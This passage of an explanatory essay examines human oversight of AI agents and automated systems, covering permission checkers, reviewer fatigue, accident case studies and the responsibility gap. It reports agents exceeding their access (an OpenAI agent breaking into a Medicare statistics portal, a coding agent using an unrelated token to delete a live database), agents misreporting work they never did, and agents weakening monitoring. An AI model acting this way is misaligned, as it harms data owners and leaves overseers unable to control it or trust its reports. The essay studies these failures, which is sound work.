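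Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, independently tested the permission checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code, and the results were much worse. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old files from a set of experiments without saying whose, and the agent tries to delete a colleague's. All three checkers approved more than half of the actions that went beyond what the task was supposed to allow. Using a stronger model didn't reliably help. When the researchers added the missing limits to the request, the checkers approved far fewer of these actions, and when the agents repeated the tasks with those limits, they stopped proposing them. The samples were small, but the improvement was large for every product.

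Most of the violated limits appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so the checkers couldn't enforce them. The person who made the request may know a limit but not have thought to mention it, and a permission request gives them a chance to remember. A company that removes permission requests should therefore state its limits more explicitly at the start.

Replacing the human approver with an automated checker delegates the checking as well as the work. People keep indirect control, because they can write rules for the checker, examine what it blocks and turn it off, but they give up direct control over the actions it approves. Someone who read each request carefully loses more control than someone who approved everything by reflex and so had little real authority to lose. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves,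 so they need to recognise those changes in advance.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later version extended this to every plan. In late October, Anthropic began making it the default in most of its other Claude apps. In the February study, people typically moved away from step-by-step approval after many sessions with the agent. New users now start without step-by-step approval, before they have learned what the agent tends to get wrong, so they may monitor it less actively than the experienced users who chose to let it run.

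### What supervisors notice

Monitoring works only if people can see that something has gone wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a fault that made a check fail, or had a fault that the available checks didn't reveal. The researchers recorded where people looked, what they clicked and how confident they were. People readily found faults when a check failed. They often missed the other faults while remaining highly confident, because they either misread evidence of the fault or ran general checks that couldn't expose it.

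In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, Dissanayake and colleagues found that some deliberately skipped checks on unimportant work, while others realised only later that they had stopped paying attention. One started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. People can also miss things while trying to watch. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants followed an agent's written plan in one part of the screen and its actions on a website in another. Eight described switching back and forth, often missing actions because the page changed too fast.

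In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for "delegation failures", in which an agent handles a task in a way its user didn't expect. They found 4,367 posts that described at least one and sorted the failures into 23 categories. The most common were running without making progress (15.4% of the failures), ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) and departing from the expected course, such as an agreed plan (11.5%). Reviewing an agent's plan therefore gives people limited control, since the agent may not follow the plan they approved.

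The researchers then showed examples to 73 experienced users, who rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 categories, failures that users rated as more serious also tended to be rated as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Users rated bypassing security controls and exposing private information as the most serious failures. Flattery was common and easy to notice, but no participant mentioned it when asked to recall a failure unaided.

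These ratings are impressions, and nobody measured how often people would notice each failure. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category. Experience may explain part of the correlation, because people who had encountered a failure tended to rate it as less serious and easier to notice than people who hadn't. A rare kind of failure could therefore look both severe and hard to spot because few of its raters had encountered it. But the pattern is plausible, since people can see when an agent is stuck, whereas an agent that deletes the wrong folder may report that everything went well.

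People can't rely on an agent's own report of its work. About 10% of the failures described on Reddit involved an agent misreporting what it had done, such as claiming to have updated a file it never touched. Mittal and colleagues suggest giving users evidence recorded by the system, such as screenshots, and organising the record of an agent's work by goal instead of chronologically. An administrator could then open "remove old files" and see every folder the agent deleted for that purpose.

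### Whether oversight wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people gradually get worse at overseeing agents as they do it. As in the industrial plants Bainbridge described, supervisors get less practice at the task and lose track of what the machine is doing. An agent's frequent requests also encourage them to approve quickly.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that training could create. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well. A tired user is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim, so training on approvals could produce more such summaries, which discourage careful reading. For instance, a storage agent might learn to write "removed 40 obsolete folders" instead of listing their contents. The loop follows naturally from training on approvals, but Mitchell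 and colleagues present it as a possibility and don't demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

They propose six groups of remedies:

- Deliberate friction: a reviewer records their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation.
- Better choice of decisions: the agent groups related actions for review and asks only where human judgement is necessary.
- Monitoring of the overseer: a company plants known errors and checks whether reviewers catch them.
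- Training: people regularly do the task without the agent and learn to recognise when their attention is slipping.
- Scheduling: overseers take breaks, work in shifts and rotate between tasks.
- Role design: whoever approves an action has the necessary expertise and doesn't benefit from approving it.

At the storage company, the last of these would rule out an administrator whose bonus depends on a lower bill. Planted errors would measure attention much better than approval rates do, and Anthropic's test with the swapped command worked the same way. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge performance.

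Mitchell and colleagues respond to three opposing views. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, often faster than that person can follow. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but point out that tired people may not read them and that explanations can be wrong. The third is that well-aligned agents, which reliably do what people want, won't need oversight. They answer that developers have not yet shown they can build such agents, and that training on people's preferences carries over the weaknesses of the people giving the feedback.

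The case for adaptation seems stronger than this reply suggests. Experienced Claude Code users interrupted more often than newcomers, and participants in Mittal and colleagues' study who had encountered a failure thought it was easier to notice. But experienced users also let the agent take far more actions without approval, so they may be adapting to its speed partly by checking less. Most of the evidence for lasting harm comes from other kinds of automation, users' own reports and studies of people writing or deciding with AI, so it is still unclear whether overseeing agents erodes a person's skills, or how quickly. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the developers said both that agents reduced their workload and that at least five of ten supervision activities were very mentally demanding. This shows that supervision is tiring, but not that it makes people worse at supervising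 over time.

Making permission requests more demanding could also backfire, because people who already find them tiresome may switch them off. In Anthropic's August data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests switched off. An employer can prevent this by locking the settings, and can also schedule breaks and rotations, but people who use an agent alone have to set these limits themselves.

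## Loss of control in trading, transport, weapons, medicine and software

The testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's study came to no harm because the commands never ran. Supervisors outside the laboratory have lost hundreds of millions of dollars and killed people, and official investigators have reconstructed some of these cases almost second by second. The cases can be compared by what people delegated, what the supervisor could see, how long the supervisor had to intervene, and whether anyone could undo the effect. Whether a veto is usable depends on the time to intervene and whether the effect can be undone.

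These cases aren't a representative sample. Agencies write long reports about disasters and almost nothing about routine operation, so their reports show how people lose control but not how often. The best evidence here on frequency comes from robotaxi mileage and a large medical trial, and both are fairly encouraging.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012, the broker Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, took each customer's order and sent it to the exchanges as one or more smaller orders. SMARS followed fixed rules and chose nothing that its programmers hadn't already settled. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US stock market regulator, describes what happened when the wrong rules ran. (Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.)

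SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg used a counter to detect when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

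On 1 August, orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending new orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some stocks, and in others it had sold $3.15 billion more than it held. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

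Starting at 8:01 that morning, about an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account, but the account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell what was causing the growth. Their monitoring tool also gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits that applied, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

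Knight's staff tried to find the fault while SMARS kept trading. They understandably suspected the new code, since it was the most recent change, and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. This started Power Peg on those servers too. Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the orders whatever the cause, but Knight had given its technicians no guidance on when to do that.

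An automatic limit would have worked far faster than any person. The account had a limit of $2 million, which Knight hadn't connected to anything that could stop orders. If the $6.65 billion of unwanted positions had grown evenly over 45 minutes (2,700 seconds), they would have passed $2 million after

$$2{,}700 \times \frac{2}{6{,}650} \approx 0.8 \text{ seconds}$$

Even a limit a hundred times higher would have stopped the trading in under a minute and a half.

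Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live prices. Knight fixed the system responsible and added an item to a checklist, but according to the SEC, it didn't consider whether it could stop mistaken orders from other systems.

Knight lost control completely even though no machine acted autonomously. Everything SMARS did that morning followed from its code. But a fixed procedure is predictable only to someone who knows which procedure is running, and nobody at Knight knew that this code was there and active.

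### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber had delegated all the driving on a mapped route to the car, and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, combined the car's own data with video of the operator:

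| Time before impact | What the driving system did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 seconds | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looked down |
| 2.6 seconds | Classified her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looked down |
| 1.5 seconds | Classified her as "other", partly in its lane, and planned to steer around her | Looked down |
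| 1.2 seconds | Recognised an emergency and held back from braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looked at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Gave up control to the operator | Began to steer |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system tracked the woman for the whole 5.6 seconds without correctly predicting her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movements and predicted her path afresh. It treated a "vehicle" in the next lane as likely to continue along that lane, and an "other" object as stationary. Uber's engineers hadn't designed the system to account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

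By the time it recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 miles per hour, or 19.3 metres per second. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. Even if the brakes had reached that limit at once, the car would have needed

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 27 \text{ metres}$$

to stop, and it had about 22 metres left. Braking could still have made the impact less severe. But the system was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision altogether. Uber had also added the one-second pause, during which the operator heard nothing, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason.

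The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. Nineteen minutes earlier, the same operator had taken three seconds to assume control after another alert from the system. Her ability to override the system therefore depended entirely on watching the road herself, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

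The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and in the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. By then she had completed this route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Experiments on attention would predict complacency in conditions close to these. Uber recorded its operators on camera but seldom checked the footage, and it had stopped putting a second operator in the car.

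Uber had also switched off a safeguard that didn't depend on anyone's attention. The car, a Volvo, had its own collision warning and automatic brakes, which turned off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both gave them. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well Volvo's system would have performed, but those speeds are far below the 39 miles per hour of the actual crash.

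### Waymo on and off the freeway

Waymo's robotaxis have no operator who could become distracted. The passenger chooses a destination but does not drive, so the company and, through permits, regulators control how the cars drive.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling their repeated entry into work zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department had already restricted Waymo once, after incidents in construction zones on 18 May, and Waymo had taken corrective steps. Three of its cars then entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, as Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports, and a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. A widely shared video showed a Waymo trying to pass police who were holding back traffic, according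 to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere. It had been driving on them in five of its areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*). Its cars continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets.

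Their safety record there is very good. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, either carrying passengers or empty. The company calculates that they were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, or 0.7 per million miles, while human drivers would have had about 1,026, or 3.8 per million miles, over the same distance.

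Waymo has an obvious interest in this figure, but an independent study found a similar one. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a safety institute funded by insurers, reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the study found 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small. *Rise of the machines*, the study itself, also found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often, as one would expect from a driver that isn't distracted by a phone, and were hit from behind 40% less often.

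The freeway ban is consistent with the 82% figure. According to an earlier edition of Waymo's data page, the benchmarks come from human driving on surface streets, so the comparison can't show how safe the cars are on freeways. The comparison also counts only crashes, so a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone has no effect on the crash rate. Waymo says nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents. If such a car killed a road worker once in several hundred million miles, the average would barely change. The department had a reason to act on the incidents before anyone was killed.

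Delegation at this scale also changes how people can correct mistakes. A regulator can take every Waymo off the freeway with one order, but it has no comparable way to rid all of a state's human drivers of a bad habit. The cars also share software, so a weakness in one is probably a weakness in all of them. Waymo tried and failed to fix the problem in the almost six months between the May incidents and the November order.

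### Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft

The Patriot is an American air defence system that can detect, classify and attack targets with very little help from its crew. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both people on board.

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2004) reports that the Patriot system classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar and would have been heading for the Patriot crew. The classification criteria covered many missiles from around the world, rather than only those Iraq was likely to fire. The jet didn't answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a fault on board.

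The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had little access to what other units could see. If they had waited, the jet's changing path would probably have led the system to reclassify it. But if the object had been a missile, waiting might have killed them.

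The crew were in the loop because they launched the missile themselves, but all the evidence they had came from the machine.

In April, another Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board's review, *Patriot System Performance* (2005), found that Patriot had done well against real missiles, engaging all nine that threatened the areas it was defending. But its largely automatic procedures were suited to a heavy missile attack rather than a war with many friendly aircraft in the sky. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot radars might observe each one many times, so even a very unlikely error could be expected to happen.

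As a rough illustration, suppose the system mistakes one sortie in 20,000 for a missile, which makes it right about 99.995% of the time on aircraft. Over 41,000 sorties it would still raise about two false alarms, alongside nine for real missiles. The crew see only these 11 alarms. If they always fire, they will be wrong nearly a fifth of the time, even though they may have heard, correctly, that the system almost never misidentifies an aircraft. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

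Public evidence about newer weapons is much weaker. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025), a report for the think tank CSIS, describes drones that steer themselves over the last stretch of a flight. An operator chooses the target and delegates the final approach to software, which keeps the drone on course even if jamming cuts the radio link. Bondar reports that this raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to around 70–80%. However, the operator may lose the video feed just before impact, and with it the ability to call off the attack.

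It is harder to establish whether machines also choose targets. In 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Examining a captured drone can reveal what its makers built it to do, but not what an operator did on a particular flight. A country at war also has reasons to publicise its enemy's weapons, and manufacturers have reasons to exaggerate. It is therefore safer to claim that weapons in 2025 and 2026 steered themselves towards targets that people had chosen. How often they chose the targets themselves remains uncertain.

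### Prescriptions and mammograms

In medicine, some people have decided in advance how much control to give up. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

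Physicians' oversight decreases as the number of patients grows. A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they take effect for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample. Experienced Claude Code users similarly move from approving decisions beforehand to reviewing them afterwards, but the physicians' schedule depends on the number of patients, not on how confident or tired the supervisor is.

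The numbers in the schedule limit what it can reveal. If a share $p$ of prescriptions are wrong and the reviewers recognise every mistake, the chance of seeing none in $n$ prescriptions is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If the AI makes one mistake in every 100 prescriptions, a physician has a 37% chance of finding nothing wrong in the first 100, but less than a 1% chance of finding nothing wrong in 500. If it makes one in every 1,000, the chance of finding nothing wrong in 500 is still 61%. The early stages can therefore rule out a system that is often wrong, but not one that occasionally makes a serious mistake. That is probably acceptable for acne creams, since a patient with irritated skin can usually just stop using them. The same schedule would be a poor test for a drug that could kill with one dose. Utah also allows another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, where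 the patient has at least taken the drug before.

Breast cancer screening is a better-tested example of successful delegation. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A randomised trial of about 106,000 women compared this standard reading with a system in which AI gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read the examination.

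*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and didn't cause more false alarms. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which include those that screening missed, were 12% less common in the AI group, although that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI reduced radiologists' reading by 44%.

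The hospitals delegated a fairly narrow decision to the AI, which was how much human attention each examination received. A radiologist still looked at every examination and decided whether to call the woman back. Most women had one fewer person checking their images, so human control was lower in a simple sense, but the results were better. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than Waymo's mileage, because the two groups of women should differ only in how the hospitals read their scans. The trial can't show whether radiologists would still find cancers as well if the AI broke down after several years of use, a concern that the Polish colonoscopy study raised.

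### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, someone at OpenAI gave an internal AI agent a research task about medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and messages that the Australian government later released. The agent tried to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. Early on 19 June, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

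According to OpenAI, the agent made the server run commands sent through the public reporting page, without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files on the server, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or deleted anything. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said nobody believed at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information.

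This is a clear example of open delegation. The task named a subject and left the agent to find the sources, so breaking into a government server for statistics was one way to complete it. The agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI normally builds into its public models, which makes the case weaker evidence about the agents that ordinary customers use.

If anyone was watching while it happened, they didn't stop it. OpenAI discovered the breach in a later review that covered billions of training and evaluation runs:

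| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its server | 88 |
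| 19 September | The prime minister's office and other senior bodies have heard about it | 92 |

OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 in the morning to an address for public reports of security problems. Staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox. An official review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government, whose procedures worked well for malicious attacks but weren't designed to recognise such a novel incident.

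The delay mattered because Services Australia couldn't repair a weakness it didn't know about. For 83 days, anybody else who found the same route could have used it. Nobody can reverse the disclosure of a file to an agent's developer the way a company can restore a folder from a recycle bin, so telling the owner quickly was the only useful remedy left.

A developer also cannot assume that its monitoring will stay in place. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring.

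### What the cases share and where they differ

In each of these failures, someone still had the formal power to prevent the harm. Knight could have disconnected its router, the operator in Tempe could have braked, the Patriot crew could have held fire, and OpenAI could have stopped its agent.

More often, the information that should have prompted someone to act existed but didn't reach that person in a usable form. It was in 97 emails, in the car's tracking data, and in the records of the agent's run. The Patriot shootdown is different because the crew promptly received the system's conclusion, which was wrong. A louder alarm would only have made them more certain of it. They needed a separate source of evidence, such as contact with other units.

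Having more time to intervene helped less than one might expect. The time available ranged from a fraction of a second in Tempe to almost three months in Australia, and people used it in neither case. Extra time helps only if someone is looking for problems, and for 54 days OpenAI apparently didn't know there was one.

The systems' freedom to choose their means also mattered less than the accidents' reputation might suggest. Only the Medicare agent had real freedom. Knight's router had none, and Patriot applied criteria that engineers had written years earlier. In both cases, speed and poor information were enough to make human supervision fail. Knight, however, could at least find and remove the exact lines of code responsible. OpenAI can block the route its agent took, but an agent that looks for another source when one denies it access may find a route nobody has thought to block.

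The appropriate remedy varies too. At Knight and in Tempe, the most promising remedy was more automation of a simple kind, such as a trading limit that stops orders or brakes that work when the driver is looking elsewhere. These devices enforce decisions that people had time to think through in advance. For Patriot, the Defense Science Board wanted people to do more, which makes sense if they have a minute and can get better information, but adding a person to a process that lasts 0.2 seconds would achieve nothing.

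Less direct control came with better results in Swedish breast screening and on the streets where Waymo operates, and probably also in Patriot's defence against real missiles. Unlike the failures, the first two involve narrow tasks that recur thousands of times and mistakes that someone eventually counts. People can therefore find out whether the machine does better than they do, and take the task back if it doesn't. The comparison holds only for the conditions it covers, as the freeway incidents showed. Nobody can make such a comparison for a task like "research medical spending", because the next agent given that instruction may do something entirely different.

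| Case | What people delegated | What the supervisor could see | Time to intervene | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Sending orders by fixed rules | Unread emails, then growing positions with no alerts | 89 minutes before trading, then 45 minutes of mounting losses | No, Knight had to trade its way out at a loss |
| Uber in Tempe, 2018 | All driving on a mapped route | The road, if she watched it | A few seconds by eye, 0.2 seconds after the alert | No |
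| Waymo on freeways, 2026 | All driving | For the regulator, incidents after they happened | None for the passenger, months for the regulator | Waymo reported no injuries, but a fatal crash would be permanent |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Detecting and classifying targets | The system's classification and little else | About a minute | No |
| Self-steering drones, 2025 | The final approach to a chosen target | Video, until jamming cuts the link | Seconds or none | No |
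| Utah prescriptions, 2026 | Choosing an acne treatment from a short list | Every prescription at first, later a sample | Before treatment for the first 100 patients, afterwards for the rest | Usually, by stopping the treatment |
| Swedish mammography, 2026 | How many radiologists read each scan | Every scan, with the AI's marks | As long as the radiologist needs | False alarms yes, missed cancers only in part |
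| Medicare portal, 2026 | Finding information on medical spending | Records of the run, which OpenAI reviewed weeks later | The length of the run, with nobody stopping it | The weakness yes, the access no |

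## Who is responsible for what an autonomous agent does

In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a problem with a credential. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, the agent decided to fix it without help. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. Cursor had built the agent, another company had trained its model, and PocketOS had put it to work. All three contributed to the deletion, but none chose it. Some philosophers think nobody can fairly be held responsible in cases like this.

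### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines and other products. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, because they know what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. In both cases, whoever had control is responsible. The maker transfers control to the user through instructions, even unwritten ones, about what to expect from the product.

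A machine that learns while it works doesn't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so they miss an important meeting. The manufacturer's program was sound, but the lift had since changed its own settings. Because it learns by trial and error, it will make some errors however good the programmer is.

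Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about war. An aircraft controlled by advanced AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It hasn't misidentified them, but may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers who could stand trial instead:

- The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen. They also can't predict or control the choices of a machine that learns from experience, just as parents can't control children who have left home.
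- The commander sent the aircraft into battle, but the aircraft chose its own target.
- The aircraft can't be punished in any real sense unless it can suffer, in a way that would make people regret punishing it by mistake.

Together, the two papers support this argument:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it well enough.
2. For some of what an autonomous machine does, nobody has enough control or foresight.
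3. The machine can't be responsible either.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that autonomous machines cause.

Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines, so it will have to deal with the responsibility gap in its morality and law. Sparrow, by contrast, argues that a just war requires somebody who can be held responsible for each death, partly because relatives are entitled to know who killed their family member and why. He concludes that using an autonomous weapon is unethical if nobody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

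### Testing the premises

The argument seems to rely on too strict a standard of foresight. The storage company couldn't have known that its agent would delete an auditor's invoices, but it could have known that an agent with permission to delete files might delete something important. People are often to blame for harm they foresaw only in general, as when a driver runs a red light and hits someone.

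Matthias argues that knowing an error rate doesn't help to settle who is responsible, because even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, that is no guarantee against errors. But a company that knows a small share of its agent's deletions will be mistakes can decide whether to accept that risk, pay for a recycle bin or keep the agent away from the accounts. That knowledge is enough for the company to deserve blame if it decides carelessly.

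The premise about control is more convincing when everyone has been careful. Suppose the company blocks access to its backups, keeps deleted files for two months and tells the agent to ask about anything from accounts, but the agent still destroys something valuable in a way that no expert had thought of. It would be hard to find anyone to blame. However, Matthias's own examples show that blameless accidents can also happen without autonomy. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, Matthias thinks nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. A rover that learns to steer itself may make such accidents more common.

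Sparrow's aircraft is a harder case because it acts for reasons of its own, which might even include revenge. Sparrow acknowledges that the weapons of 2007 were more like long-range artillery, where an officer who orders fire accepts the risk that a shell will miss its target. He expects future weapons to fall between tools and responsible people, and compares them to child soldiers. Child soldiers make their own decisions in battle, so their commanders don't fully control them, but the children are too young to be fully responsible for what they do.

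This comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. Most people blame commanders severely for using child soldiers, partly because these commanders give lethal decisions to someone who can't answer for them. Sparrow would reply that this still punishes officers for killings they didn't control, but the officers did control whether to send the children, or the aircraft, into battle.

For now, it is probably safest to assume that the machine itself can't be responsible. The storage company can switch its agent off or change its instructions, but few people would call this punishment. But we expect responsible people to give reasons for what they did, and an agent, unlike a landmine, can do this, though its reasons may be wrong.

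### Blame, liability and the duty to explain

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. He also counts someone as responsible if they should be able to explain themselves, or if others may rightly resent or praise them. These ideas are worth separating because when an agent causes harm, somebody may have to pay for the harm or explain it even if nobody is to blame.

| | Blame | Liability | Duty to explain |
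|---|---|---|---|
| What it settles | Who acted wrongly | Who pays for the harm | Who must account for what happened |
| What it requires | Enough knowledge and control to have acted better | Whatever the law specifies, which may not include fault | Records, and someone who can interpret them |
| Can an AI agent bear it? | Not if blame requires the capacity to suffer | Not at present, since it has no legal standing or money | Partly, but its account may be inaccurate |
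| After the invoices are deleted | The administrator or a manager, if they ignored an obvious risk | The company, if the invoices belonged to a client with a valid claim | The company, probably with the developer's help |

The argument for a responsibility gap is mainly about blame. A legislature can make a company pay for accidents the company couldn't have prevented, and many people would think this fair if the company profits from the activity. Blaming a person for something they couldn't have prevented is much harder to justify.

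Some philosophers divide the gap further, according to what is missing: somebody to blame, somebody who can explain the harm to its victims, an official who can explain it to the public, or somebody who feels responsible for preventing it. These problems have different remedies. A client might learn from a good log why their files disappeared, but not from an administrator's punishment. A log won't make anyone look for danger in advance, but giving somebody that job might, as it did when researchers made one agent in a team responsible for safety.

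### Responsibility for the decision to delegate

Many critics of the argument reply that people are responsible for handing over the task. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander has some control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm, because being in command is a way of controlling what happens. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, argues that our moral understanding of war is enough to determine who is to blame for wrongful killing by such weapons. Müller, in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, goes further and claims that these weapons would make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes.

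The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face shows how many choices a decision to delegate can involve. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, notes that an agent OpenAI was evaluating took about 17,600 actions over several days without a person directing each one. But OpenAI had instructed the system to pursue advanced hacking, reduced its tendency to refuse such work, and relied on containment that failed. Saying only that the agent "went rogue" leaves out those choices.

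However, responsibility for delegating isn't quite the same as responsibility for the result. An employer who gives a stranger the keys without checking their references is careless, but is not a thief if the stranger steals. Similarly, the storage company may be to blame for its vague instruction and generous permissions, but less so than if its staff had chosen to make the deletion. In Sparrow's case, a commander who took a small, reasonable risk would deserve far less blame than a pilot who knowingly bombed surrendering soldiers. If the reply is right, somebody is to blame in most realistic cases, but perhaps nobody deserves as much blame as the act seems to warrant.

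Criminal law leaves more room for a gap in responsibility. According to UMBC's *Should Humans Create "Killer Robots"?*, commanders are liable for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. A robot has no criminal state of mind, so its actions may not count as a crime for which the commander is liable. A state could still prosecute a commander for their own recklessness, but only if it could show that the risk was obvious enough.

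### Whether a gap would matter

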